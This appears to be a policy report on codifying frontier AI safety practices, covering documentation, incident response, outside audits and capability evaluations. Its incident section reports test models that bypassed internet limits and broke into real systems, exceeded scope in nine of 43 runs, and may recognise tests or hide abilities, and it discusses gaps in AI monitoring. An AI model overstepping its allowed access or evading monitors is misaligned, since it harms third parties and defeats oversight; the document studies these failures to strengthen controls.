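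This lets engineers try a practice and drop it if it fails, which is much harder once the practice is in a standard. The weakness is that AISI depends on the companies' cooperation. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make them share their models. A developer could therefore avoid the practices that would burden it most, and best practice would then reflect what the willing companies find convenient.

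An earlier British project shows that the route can be quick. The UK government published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) as a voluntary document on 31 January 2025 and planned to use it to create a global standard at ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body. By 2026, a European standard set baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. SIST, Slovenia's standards institute, lists it in *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026).

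Another European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* on cybersecurity under the EU AI Act, has moved more slowly. It was due to go out for public enquiry in August 2025 but didn't until May 2026, and publication is planned for January 2027. The draft is meant to give objective criteria for deciding whether a technical or organisational measure adequately achieves its goal. Such criteria are close to a pass mark, which may be one reason the draft has taken longer than a set of baseline requirements.

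### The case against waiting

Some practices mature only because a rule makes people use them. Owners who don't have to fit a crack alarm may never fit one, and then nobody learns how it performs across thousands of boilers. A rule can create that record, along with a market for better alarms and a profession of people who know how to test them. Critics of waiting can add that manufacturers have an interest in keeping the evidence thin as long as this postpones a rule.

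The other argument is that a legislature may reasonably act on less proof when a mistake could kill thousands of people than it would want before regulating a minor hazard. The German Constitutional Court reasoned along these lines in Kalkar when it required a lower probability of damage for graver harm. The British parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made a related case for AI in *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), arguing that the most capable models are advancing faster than people's ability to manage the risks. The gaps it lists include powers to gain access to models, independent checks of safety claims, compulsory incident reports and a power to stop.

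Most of those are powers and process steps, which depend less on good measurement. The committee's list also begins with the need to define harms and acceptable risks, which takes more than urgency. Even if a regulator can demand access to a model next month, it cannot set a defensible pass mark that soon if nobody has a valid measure.

### The reply

People who favour waiting answer that early rules are hard to remove. The US fusible plug rule of 1852 was still in force when physicists first studied systematically how the plugs deteriorate. Many organisations kept requiring regular password changes after NIST advised against them. Once firms have bought equipment and inspectors have learned a method, both have a reason to defend it, so a better method must overcome their resistance as well as be shown to work.

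Those who write the first rules can also write them to suit themselves. In September 2026 The Information reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned a body called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to start by early 2027 without government oversight. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, its standards would cover tests of models before release, reports of incidents and the certification of outside auditors. The three companies know more about these models than almost anyone, which is a good reason to involve them. But they would also be setting the criteria for their own auditors, and a smaller competitor might have to adopt test methods designed around their systems. (They had first wanted a body with federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration.)

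Compulsory use produces evidence if the rule also requires people to record what happens, report it to someone outside the company, and leave a comparison group where that is ethical. Compulsion alone can fail to do so, as when organisations made their staff change passwords for more than 25 years before anybody measured the effect. A legislature that codifies a practice early in order to learn from it should therefore write the reporting duty first.

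The risk of grave harm is a clearer reason to act early than to require any particular method. If the danger is severe and the proposed safeguard is unproven, giving regulators the power to refuse permission may be safer than requiring the safeguard.

### A formula for the choice

The two sides are partly arguing about quantities, so it helps to write them down. Codify now if

(1 − p) × B × D > p × L × R

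Here *p* is the chance that the practice is wrong, *B* is the yearly benefit if it is right, and *D* is the years of delay the committee avoids by acting now. *L* is the yearly loss from a wrong rule, and *R* is the number of years until somebody revises it. The left side is the expected benefit given up by waiting, and the right side is the expected loss prevented by waiting.

Suppose the committee could require the crack alarm now or wait two years for better evidence, so *D* is 2. The rule would save $10 million a year if the alarm works. There is a 30% chance that it doesn't, in which case the rule would cost $8 million a year, through needless shutdowns and through inspections that owners skip because they trust the alarm. With a review after three years and two more years of redrafting, *R* is 5:

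- Expected benefit of acting now: 0.7 × 10 × 2 = 14
- Expected loss: 0.3 × 8 × 5 = 12

The committee should act, but the margin is small. If the chance of a mistake were 35% instead of 30%, the figures would be 13 and 14 and the advice would reverse, and no committee can estimate that chance to within five percentage points.

If the rule expired after one year, *R* would be 1 and the expected loss would fall to 2.4, against the same 14. The break-even value of *p* would rise from 33% to 71%, so the committee could act while being far less sure of the alarm. Shortening the life of a rule is often easier than improving the evidence for it.

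### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that waiting reveals whether the practice works. If two more years would expose only half of the mistakes, the committee would still make the other half after waiting. Waiting would then prevent an expected loss of 6 instead of 12, and the case for acting now would be stronger. A proposal to wait should therefore include a plan for research during the wait.

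It also assumes that the committee can choose *R*, but codifying a practice can itself make the practice last. If the committee planned to drop the alarm after one year but owners and insurers kept requiring it for six more, the loss would continue for seven years and total 16.8, more than the benefit. The entrenchment argument therefore applies even to rules with an expiry date.

Higher stakes don't always favour action, because they can increase the possible loss as well as the benefit. If only the benefit grows tenfold, the comparison becomes 140 against 12. But if a false sense of security would lead people to run boilers they would otherwise have shut down, the loss may also grow tenfold, making the comparison 140 against 120, the same ratio as before. Some losses can't be included in the second number at all, because revising a rule will not bring back people who died while it was in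 force.

The formula doesn't account for how benefits and costs are distributed, although here the benefits go largely to workers and the costs to owners. It also covers only two choices, when the committee could publish a technical specification now and a standard later, or codify some parts and not others. Whoever picks the numbers has a lot of influence over the result, so the committee should publish its estimates with their ranges and ask someone who disagrees with the proposal to supply a second set.

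### Rules set by a date

The White House has begun with deadlines. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that on 29 September 2026 the White House announced an accord with AI companies alongside an executive order, and that the vice president said the administration preferred working with the companies to regulating them. The accord contained four commitments without dates. In early December the six signatories, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, agreed on some deadlines with the administration's AI task force.

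Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that by 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance. These commitments are all voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

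These are nearly all process steps, and a deadline suits most of them. A company can set up a team without any validated measure and change the arrangement the following month if it works badly, so *R* is small. A deadline also prevents the companies from discussing definitions indefinitely. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the accord in many respects as a path to self-regulation, but finds that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered.

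The audits are the weak point. The companies have to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, and without a standard, an auditor can only check a company against the company's own promises or the auditor's opinion. NIST put conformity checks in its middle tier for this reason. Hiring early could still be useful if the auditors help make the standards precise enough to check, though they would then be auditing rules they helped write.

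The January deadline doesn't determine the pass marks either. Six companies could meet it with six different sets of minimum standards, just as developers each set different thresholds for help with biological weapons. If the companies published their standards, outsiders could see which parts they already share, but the dated commitments require them only to announce a roadmap, not to publish the standards.

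## Frontier AI: documentation, incident handling and outside audits

Documentation, incident handling and outside audits consist largely of procedures, so a committee might expect to codify them sooner than tests of what a model can do. They also depend on each other. An auditor usually starts with the developer's documents, and an incident may reveal what both the documents and the audit missed. If nobody has supplied the evidence that a part needs, its grade is "not met", because the burden of proof is on those who want to make it mandatory.

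### What model and system cards contain

Most frontier developers publish a model card or a longer "system card" with a major release. It typically covers the model's intended uses, the developer's tests for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour, and the safeguards. Anthropic also publishes a periodic risk report, which is closer to an argument than a fact sheet. Its *Risk Report* (2026) uses eight claims to assess the danger from misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The first claim is that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities. Anthropic concedes, as one limitation, that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

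NIST's planned standard has a narrower subject. The *Extended Outline* (2025), which preceded the full draft of July 2026, distinguishes between documents about a dataset, a model and a whole system, including the software that connects and constrains its models. The outline covers only public documents about datasets and models. NIST left systems out because fewer people have studied or tried documenting them. The names can mislead, since a developer's "system card" is often mostly about a model and its tests. The terms therefore partly meet the tests for agreement and measurement, because people can tell the three objects apart but don't label them consistently.

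NIST's template consists of fields, each covering one characteristic or a set of related ones. NIST intends the template to include the fields that have broad consensus and to leave most of the guidance on filling them in to later work, possibly a second standard. NIST also asked reviewers which parts of the templates should be required, recommended or suggested.

The parts of this practice have matured at different speeds. Most of the industry accepts the process step, which is publishing a card with certain fields. The rules for filling in each field, which are the measurement method, are less settled. NIST found many guidelines and templates that "are not clearly aligned". For example, two developers could both report results for hacking tests, but one might give the average of a thousand attempts and the other the best of five. NIST was also still asking people what the pass mark should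 be, meaning the minimum that a card must contain.

### Do developers comply, and does it help?

Developers usually publish safety documents, but these often lack the detail needed to judge the work they describe. xAI's release of Grok 4 without a model card stood out because publishing one is normal. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of an evaluation or shows whether the developer softened or withheld bad results. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) reports that researchers at AI companies read competitors' system cards and risk reports to learn how others handle practical problems such as monitoring, but usually don't find the detail they need. If specialists with the same job can't reproduce a safeguard from its description, a regulator probably can't judge it either.

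It is harder to show that better documents reduce harm, and NIST doesn't assume that they do. Its outline describes possible effects as ranges, such as more or less trust or faster or slower releases, and treats transparency as an intermediate outcome. A published card can prevent an accident only if the developer reports truthfully and somebody reads the card, understands it and is able to act on it. Writing the card may also help by making staff examine their own decisions, which NIST treats as a separate effect from that of the published text. However, published test results that help customers choose a model can also help attackers.

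Companies publish cards in the ordinary course of business, so the process step meets the readiness test. It only partly meets the other tests, because outsiders can see whether a card exists but not whether it is complete, and the threat model includes a developer who has reasons to leave things out. A trial could improve the grade for measurement. Two teams would fill in NIST's template for the same model, and a third would check whether the cards match.

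In German legal terms, publishing some kind of card for a model or dataset comes close to a generally acknowledged rule of technology, because practitioners know the practice and mostly follow it. A detailed common template falls short of the state of the art because it has not yet been proven in use. A technical specification could list the fields now, and a law can require publication, as California's does for safety frameworks. The rules for filling in the fields belong in a technical report until somebody has tried them.

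### How models under test reached real systems

During 2026, models being tested by several developers accessed computers belonging to organisations unconnected to the tests. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models bypassed limits on internet access and broke into live systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models entered real systems during cybersecurity exercises. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet.

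Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 internet access when it asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model's usual cyber safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. AISI has since stopped allowing internet access by default in such tests.

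*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Google and Meta also had escapes, and that many of the developers' own researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar ones may have happened over the summer. Because the causes differed, a strict rule against connecting test models to the internet would have changed AISI's procedure but would not have stopped a model from getting round a restriction or an engineer from setting one up wrongly.

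Nobody knows the true number of incidents, partly because there are so many transcripts to search. Anthropic first used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, staff collecting material for METR came across a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. Anthropic found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

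The scan found all four known cases, which is encouraging, but four cases make a small test. The exact formula behind the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 53% on the share of incidents that the scan misses. The scan also relies on Claude to recognise Claude's misconduct. Another team could run its own search of the same files, or somebody could plant transcripts of invented incidents and count how many the scan finds.

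### The ten key practices

On 16 October 2026 three US agencies published voluntary advice on preventing and handling such events. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) uses the federal government's current name for AI. (NSA is the National Security Agency, and CISA is the agency responsible for civilian cybersecurity.) The ten practices follow the course of an incident:

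| Stage | Key practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Put technical controls in place; get the organisation and its staff ready to respond |
| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity; validate and secure the monitors |
| Respond | Collect, keep and analyse evidence; limit unwanted activity and shut it down |
| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before restarting the agents |
| Report | Coordinate with affected parties; notify the government; inform the public |

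The agencies also define a control incident as one in which one or more AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed them to take and that compromise the limits their operator set. They define a near-miss as an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming a control incident but did not become one. The first definition excludes actions that an attacker instructed the agent to take, for example by hiding commands in a web page. Unlike a cybersecurity incident as usually defined, which targets a computer system, a control incident originates in the AI system. It may involve an unauthorised payment or a machine that moves when it should not.

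These definitions are useful, but two teams might classify the same incident differently. For example, an agent that is supposed to attack a simulated network but attacks a real one has arguably done what its operator asked, in the wrong place. The terms partly meet the test for agreement, since three agencies have settled on them but developers haven't yet had time to show that they will use them. They don't yet meet the test for measurement, though having several teams classify the same twenty transcripts would take a few weeks and might change that.

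### Old controls and new ones

Much of the content is established cybersecurity. Of the ten measures in the first key practice, eight refer to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general guide to managing security risks, and one refers to NIST's existing guide to incident response. These nine include giving an agent access only to what its task needs ("least privilege"), limiting its connections to a list of approved addresses where possible, and building a way to cut it off quickly. The tenth measure, giving agents clear instructions about the scope and limits of their task, has no such reference. In Anthropic's four cases, that measure would have helped only if the instructions had also been true.

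The setting is new, however. Companies normally protect their networks against outsiders and the occasional dishonest employee, whereas a tester of a frontier model puts a capable intruder inside the network and gives it tools. NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. Even proven controls drop to technology readiness level 5 at first under NASA's rule for a change of environment. Least privilege needs less new evidence than an unfamiliar device would, because it restricts an intruder regardless of the methods used. It has also worked in real test environments for AI, so "partly met" is a fair grade for readiness.

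Cybersecurity experts told CyberScoop that the environments involved in the summer's incidents had lacked technical controls and outside monitoring, so the incidents are better evidence of what happens without these controls. The record doesn't show that the controls fail against AI agents. The controls also partly meet the tests for agreement, measurement and operating record. Engineers widely accept them and can test a sandbox (an isolated test environment) by trying to get out of it, but companies did not apply them everywhere.

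Other measures have little history. The agencies recommend limiting communication between agents so that they can't coordinate, looking for places where an agent could leave notes or copies of a model, and writing a policy that software enforces in defined situations. They also recommend using AI systems to attack the controls before anyone relies on them, but only where a stray attack could not harm critical systems. They list how to do this safely for critical systems as one subject for future work.

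The hardest disagreement is over who should monitor the agents. Johnson reports that the guidance cautions against relying solely on other AI systems. Yet Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress the same month that frontier companies relied almost entirely on AI monitors because people could not keep up with the volume of data. One company alone had 481 million transcripts. METR's attack on Anthropic's own monitoring in March exposed gaps. The new measures therefore do not meet the tests for agreement or measurement, although companies have used some of them in earnest.

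The agencies also list scoring the severity of incidents as future work. Without a score, nobody can defend a threshold at which a developer must stop a test or call the government. Other official bodies see similar gaps. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces the findings of a May meeting of more than 400 people, and lists future work on updating the incident response guide, collecting evidence, and clarifying the duties of developers, deployers and users. Japan's AI safety institute (AISI) considers existing frameworks inadequate for AI systems whose reasoning nobody can observe and whose behaviour may be hard to control.

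Least privilege and restricted network access are generally acknowledged rules in ordinary computer security, and would be at least state of the art for AI agents. Controls on coordination between agents, and automated enforcement of an AI control policy, belong for now to the state of science and technology. A technical specification could already include the older controls, adapted to agents, but the newer ones need a technical report that describes the trials and failures so far. A legislature could meanwhile set the goal that developers contain the agents they test and report serious escapes, if it also provides an authority able to judge which escapes are serious.

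### Levels of assurance for audits

Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as outside verification of a developer's claims about safety and security, together with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors need deep access to non-public information to do this. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit justifies. The levels don't grade the developer, so an audit with a high AAL could find that the developer is dangerous.

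At AAL-1, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can assess mainly the properties of a particular system. Brundage and colleagues called this the peak of current practice and recommended it as a baseline for all frontier AI. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look at the organisation as a whole. This level was the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. At AAL-4, auditors could be sure the company had not deceived them about anything important.

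By the reasoning of the Kalkar case, a law that demanded AAL-4 today would have to let the authority refuse permission to every developer. AAL-1 has a better claim to be the state of the art. The terms partly meet the test for agreement, because the paper has dozens of authors from auditing groups, universities and elsewhere, although not all of them necessarily endorse every claim. It would take a trial to find out whether two auditors would assign the same level to the same audit.

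Brundage and colleagues also want findings to lapse automatically when their assumptions stop holding. A developer may change its model, the software around it or its safeguards at any time, so a conclusion that was right on the day of the audit can mislead people within weeks. For the same reason, changing a product restarts the count under the "proven in use" rule.

### Evaluators inside the company

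The most developed proposal for getting beyond AAL-1 is the embedded assessment, in which outside evaluators have much the same access as employees to a developer's systems, staff and documents, and usually work in its offices. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production. Until 2026, outside evaluators of frontier AI had mostly tested models through an external connection, from which they could learn little about how the company monitors its own agents.

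The first trial was METR's three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026. In the second, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis. According to Charnock and colleagues, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed their companies to hosting such assessments. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun to give six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team, along with company hardware and workspace (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*).

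Charnock and colleagues divide the design into seven questions: what evaluators examine, how they gather information, how long they stay, when they come, on what terms they work, what they publish, and to whom they take serious concerns. They recommend that evaluators examine at least the monitoring of internal agents, the restrictions on those agents, and the alignment of the models. Evaluators should work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer may redact sensitive information, but not findings just because it dislikes them, and evaluators should disclose whether any redaction matters to their conclusions. They should take unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body.

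The process steps partly meet the readiness test because two short trials in real companies correspond roughly to technology readiness level 7. They also partly meet the measurement test because an outsider can record what access the evaluators received and what the company redacted, and because the first trial found real faults. Two trials are too few to judge how many faults such assessments miss. Continuous assessment is too new to count as the state of the art on the strict reading.

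### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their review was fairly light and relied only on the internal version of the report, because they started before the October access arrangement. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

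Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples found only in the internal version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

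A certificate that recorded only "low risk" would have hidden the most important finding, which is that this conclusion depends on the model's limited capability. Developers are working hard to make models more capable, so the conclusion will not hold for long. The review also shows a weakness of public documentation, because a careful outsider without access to the withheld examples would have been too confident in Anthropic's monitoring.

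A second review raised a problem with relying on thresholds. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for the danger that AI systems will automate AI research, and its report includes an updated threshold for such automation. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Both sides had extensive data, and if they can still disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, that threshold isn't ready to be the sole basis for a decision.

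METR had much more access for this work than for the October review. However, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. METR was able to publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty.

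These reviews belong to a short series. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) appeared in October 2025. In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assessed another report, including the adequacy of its information and its analytical rigour. In May, METR (2026) issued both an original and an updated review of the February risk report and expected Anthropic to revise the public version accordingly. With the two reviews from the autumn, the series reached five in just over a year. This is a real operating record, but it covers only one auditor and one company, so it can't show whether two auditors would reach the same result.

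### Verification under California's SB 53

California considered requiring third-party audits and decided against it. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required them, according to Lawfare. Newsom objected that the bill would restrict all uses of frontier AI alike and did not fit the pace of technological change. He then appointed a group of experts to study the issue. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the group wrote, recommended a "trust but verify" approach. SB 53, the narrower law that followed in 2025, is based on that idea.

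In a report published by the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and her co-authors describe the logic of SB 53 as a response to an "evidence dilemma", the choice between acting too early and acting too late. The law therefore leaves developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and gives public bodies powers to verify their claims. The evidence can then inform later rules. This is a sensible way to codify process steps before anyone has a pass mark, provided that public bodies do verify the claims.

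So far, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, relies more on trust than on verification. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) notes that the law does not require independent audits. ARI, which campaigns for AI regulation, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. The Carnegie report is more favourable to the law, but it also says that California must strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

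Changing the law's terms may also be slow. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, earlier drafts let the attorney general revise key definitions by regulation, but under the final text the Department of Technology makes recommendations to the legislature.

Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with the law, which includes publishing a safety framework. The auditor can check that the framework exists and covers the required subjects, but may have to invent criteria for judging whether the developer's promises in it are adequate.

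### Should governments require audits now?

A good argument for compulsory audits is that developers have legitimate reasons to keep many details of their security and training confidential. Publication alone will therefore never let outsiders check those details, so someone with access has to do it. The trials also found useful things without an agreed standard, and advance agreements would have helped the investigators who had six days at OpenAI. Like boiler inspectors, auditors may learn what to look for mostly by doing the work.

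Krywko points out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard yet exists for what a rigorous audit involves. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told him that auditors need access to people more than to a million documents, and that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team. Few organisations could supply such a team. Chiodo also fears that evaluators who share an office and Friday drinks with a developer's staff will find it hard to criticise them. A model may also behave differently when it recognises an evaluator, which affects the validity of the auditors' tests.

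Cotra, who has worked on METR's own investigations, makes the most pointed version of this objection. She thinks talk of verifying and auditing puts "the cart before the horse", because companies' safety claims are too vague to prove or disprove, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. She still wants outsiders to investigate open questions and publish as much of the evidence as possible, so that other companies can copy what works and scientists can judge the evaluators.

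Her objection is therefore a strong argument against compulsory certificates but a weak one against compulsory access. A legislature could require developers to admit qualified outsiders and let them publish their findings, with a list of what they had to leave out, without asking for a verdict of "safe". It could also have a second team independently repeat part of each assessment. This would produce the first real evidence on whether auditors agree, which a later standard would need. However, insurers and politicians, who would like a yes or no, would have to wait for one.

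An audit duty can still degrade into form-filling. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be accredited, and want a body that audits them and can withdraw their accreditation. Those institutions take time to build. A sudden duty on many companies, like the White House deadline for hiring auditors by the end of December, creates demand before anyone can tell good auditors from bad ones. Starting with the few most advanced developers would limit the damage.

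On these grades, a technical specification could set terms for access, independence, redaction and publication. Audit criteria belong in a technical report. The amount of risk a company may accept is ready only for open proposals.

### Protecting model weights

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copies them can use the model outside the developer's control. The basic protections are long established and include restricted staff access, encryption, logs and tight limits on outgoing data. A standard can require these now, along with a recent addition from the key practices, which is to watch for ways an AI agent could copy the weights itself. The strongest attackers, such as foreign intelligence services, can recruit an employee, tamper with equipment or use a flaw that nobody else knows about, and passing an ordinary security audit is poor evidence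 that a company would withstand them. The standard should therefore not let a company claim protection against states just because it has the basic controls.

### The grades in December 2026

| Part | Agreement | Measures | Threat model | Readiness | Record | What it could bear now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Documentation** | | | | | | |
| Terms | Partly | Partly | – | – | – | Technical specification |
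| Publishing cards with set fields | Partly | Partly | Partly | Met | Partly | Technical specification; law requiring publication |
| Rules for filling in the fields | Not met | Not met | Partly | Not met | Not met | Technical report |
| Minimum content | Not met | Not met | Partly | – | Not met | Proposals in a technical report |
| **Incident handling** | | | | | | |
| Terms | Partly | Not met | – | – | – | Technical report |
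| Controls from ordinary cybersecurity | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Technical specification; law requiring containment |
| Controls specific to AI agents | Not met | Not met | Partly | Partly | Partly | Technical report |
| Finding and scoring incidents | Not met | Not met | Partly | Partly | Partly | Technical report |
| Severity at which a developer must act | Not met | Not met | Partly | – | Not met | Proposals in a technical report |
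| **Outside audits** | | | | | | |
| Terms, including the assurance levels | Partly | Not met | – | – | – | Technical report |
| Access, independence and publication | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Technical specification; law requiring access |
| Audit criteria | Not met | Not met | Partly | Partly | Partly | Technical report |
| Acceptable risk | Not met | Not met | Not met | – | Not met | Proposals in a technical report |

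## Frontier AI: capability evaluations, thresholds, safeguards and safety cases

Audit criteria and acceptable risk have low grades because both depend on knowing how dangerous a model is. Capability evaluations, thresholds, safeguards and safety cases are meant to determine that danger and manage it. Each relies on the one before, so an evaluation that measures the wrong thing also weakens the other three.

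### One evaluation, from threat to conclusion

Suppose a developer worries that criminals with little training could use its model to break into small companies' networks. The figures here are invented, but a real evaluation has the same stages:

1. State the threat: who the criminals are, what stops them now, and which missing skill the model could supply.
2. Define the ability to measure. Here it is finding and exploiting common weaknesses in a simulated office network. Choosing victims and collecting a ransom fall outside it.
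3. Assemble the tasks, in this case 250 exercises that a program can mark.
4. Fix the protocol, which covers the prompts, the tools, the number of attempts and the computing power the model may use.
5. Run the tasks and calculate a score with its uncertainty.
6. Say what the score implies about the threat.

Most of the skilled work is in the fourth stage, elicitation, where testers adjust prompts and settings to bring out the model's full ability. If they tune on the same tasks they report, the score overstates that ability because the prompts have been fitted to those tasks. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) counts this among the most common and consequential mistakes. (NAAIMES, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, brings together nine countries and the European Union.) As a starting point, *Best Practice* suggests two to five tasks for exploration,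 70 to 80% for tuning and 20 to 30% for the final score. The developer therefore uses 5 tasks for exploration and 185 for tuning, and keeps 60 for the final score.

The model solves 36 of the 60, or 60%. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 60), about 6 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 48% to 72%.

Running every task ten times gives a precise score on those tasks, but a much less precise estimate of how the model would do on similar ones. Suppose the model solves 36 of the tasks nine times in ten, and the other 24 about 15% of the time. The ten runs then give its average on these 60 tasks to within about 3 points. But the developer wants to know its average on tasks like these, and that margin is still about 10 points, because a different set of 60 could easily have been harder. Only adding more tasks will shrink it much.

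*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for NIST, separates these two kinds of accuracy. According to Future Ethics, the report finds that evaluators often confuse the two, leave their assumptions unstated, and give confidence intervals that don't match the quantity they are estimating.

At the sixth stage, the developer can say that the model solves between 50% and 70% of such tasks with these tools and this much computing power, but not yet how many more companies will suffer a break-in.

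### What the official guidance settles

NIST published the first draft of a guide to automated benchmark evaluations, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a way of scoring them. The draft has sections on choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. NAAIMES completed its own guidance, based on NIST's draft, in July.

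The points of agreement are mostly good laboratory practice. Evaluators should define what they want to measure before they start, score every model's answers in the same way, keep complete logs and report uncertainty. When one AI model marks another's answers, people should check a representative sample of the marks.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two documents were independent, because one drew on the other and the United States belongs to the network. Still, the network's nine other members had a chance to object. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, on the OECD's AI site, also describes an emerging consensus, but one that present evaluations fall short.

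NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". NIST asks readers which of the draft's practices are established, which are still emerging, and when other kinds of evaluation work better.

The NAAIMES guidance excludes tests of safeguards, tests of AI agents, and studies of how much a model helps people do something. It also excludes the interpretation of results, so the international agreement stops just before the sixth stage of the example. Two smaller questions remain open: which steps an evaluator with little money should prioritize, and whether cheaper versions of a test are good enough.

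The omission of agents matters most, because the incidents of 2026 involved models that used tools and took many steps on their own. Some of the guidance applies to agents, but their results also depend on the software around the model and the isolated environment it works in. In an earlier post, UK AISI reported a consensus that evaluators should test whole systems as well as models, but no settled practice for doing so. The network plans to cover agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

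NIST has meanwhile concentrated on how to design a test. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a four-stage method organisations can use to build their own evaluations. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) explains this focus by saying that the field is moving too fast for a specific technical standard.

### Would another laboratory get the same score?

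Two competent teams can test the same model and get different results for reasons unrelated to its abilities. Companies that host a model sometimes compress it to save money, and NAAIMES warns that the same model can have materially different capabilities at different hosts. Answers also vary between runs, even with the randomness setting at zero.

The rule for counting successes can determine whether a model crosses a capability threshold. If a model solves a task on 20% of attempts, a team that allows one attempt will report 20%. A team that allows five attempts and counts the task as solved if any succeeds will report 67%, because 1 − 0.8⁵ is 0.67. Both figures are correct, but only the second exceeds a threshold of 50%.

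The obvious remedy is an interlaboratory study of the kind engineers run under ISO 5725. The network's joint tests come closest to this. The Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes an exercise on AI agents, led by Britain, Singapore and Japan, that covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The exercise aimed to develop better shared testing methods, which are needed before anyone can measure how well laboratories agree. The institutes would then have to test the same models separately, following one written protocol, and publish how much the results vary within and between institutes. The network has ten members, about as many as the group that tested the fire tunnel in 1973.

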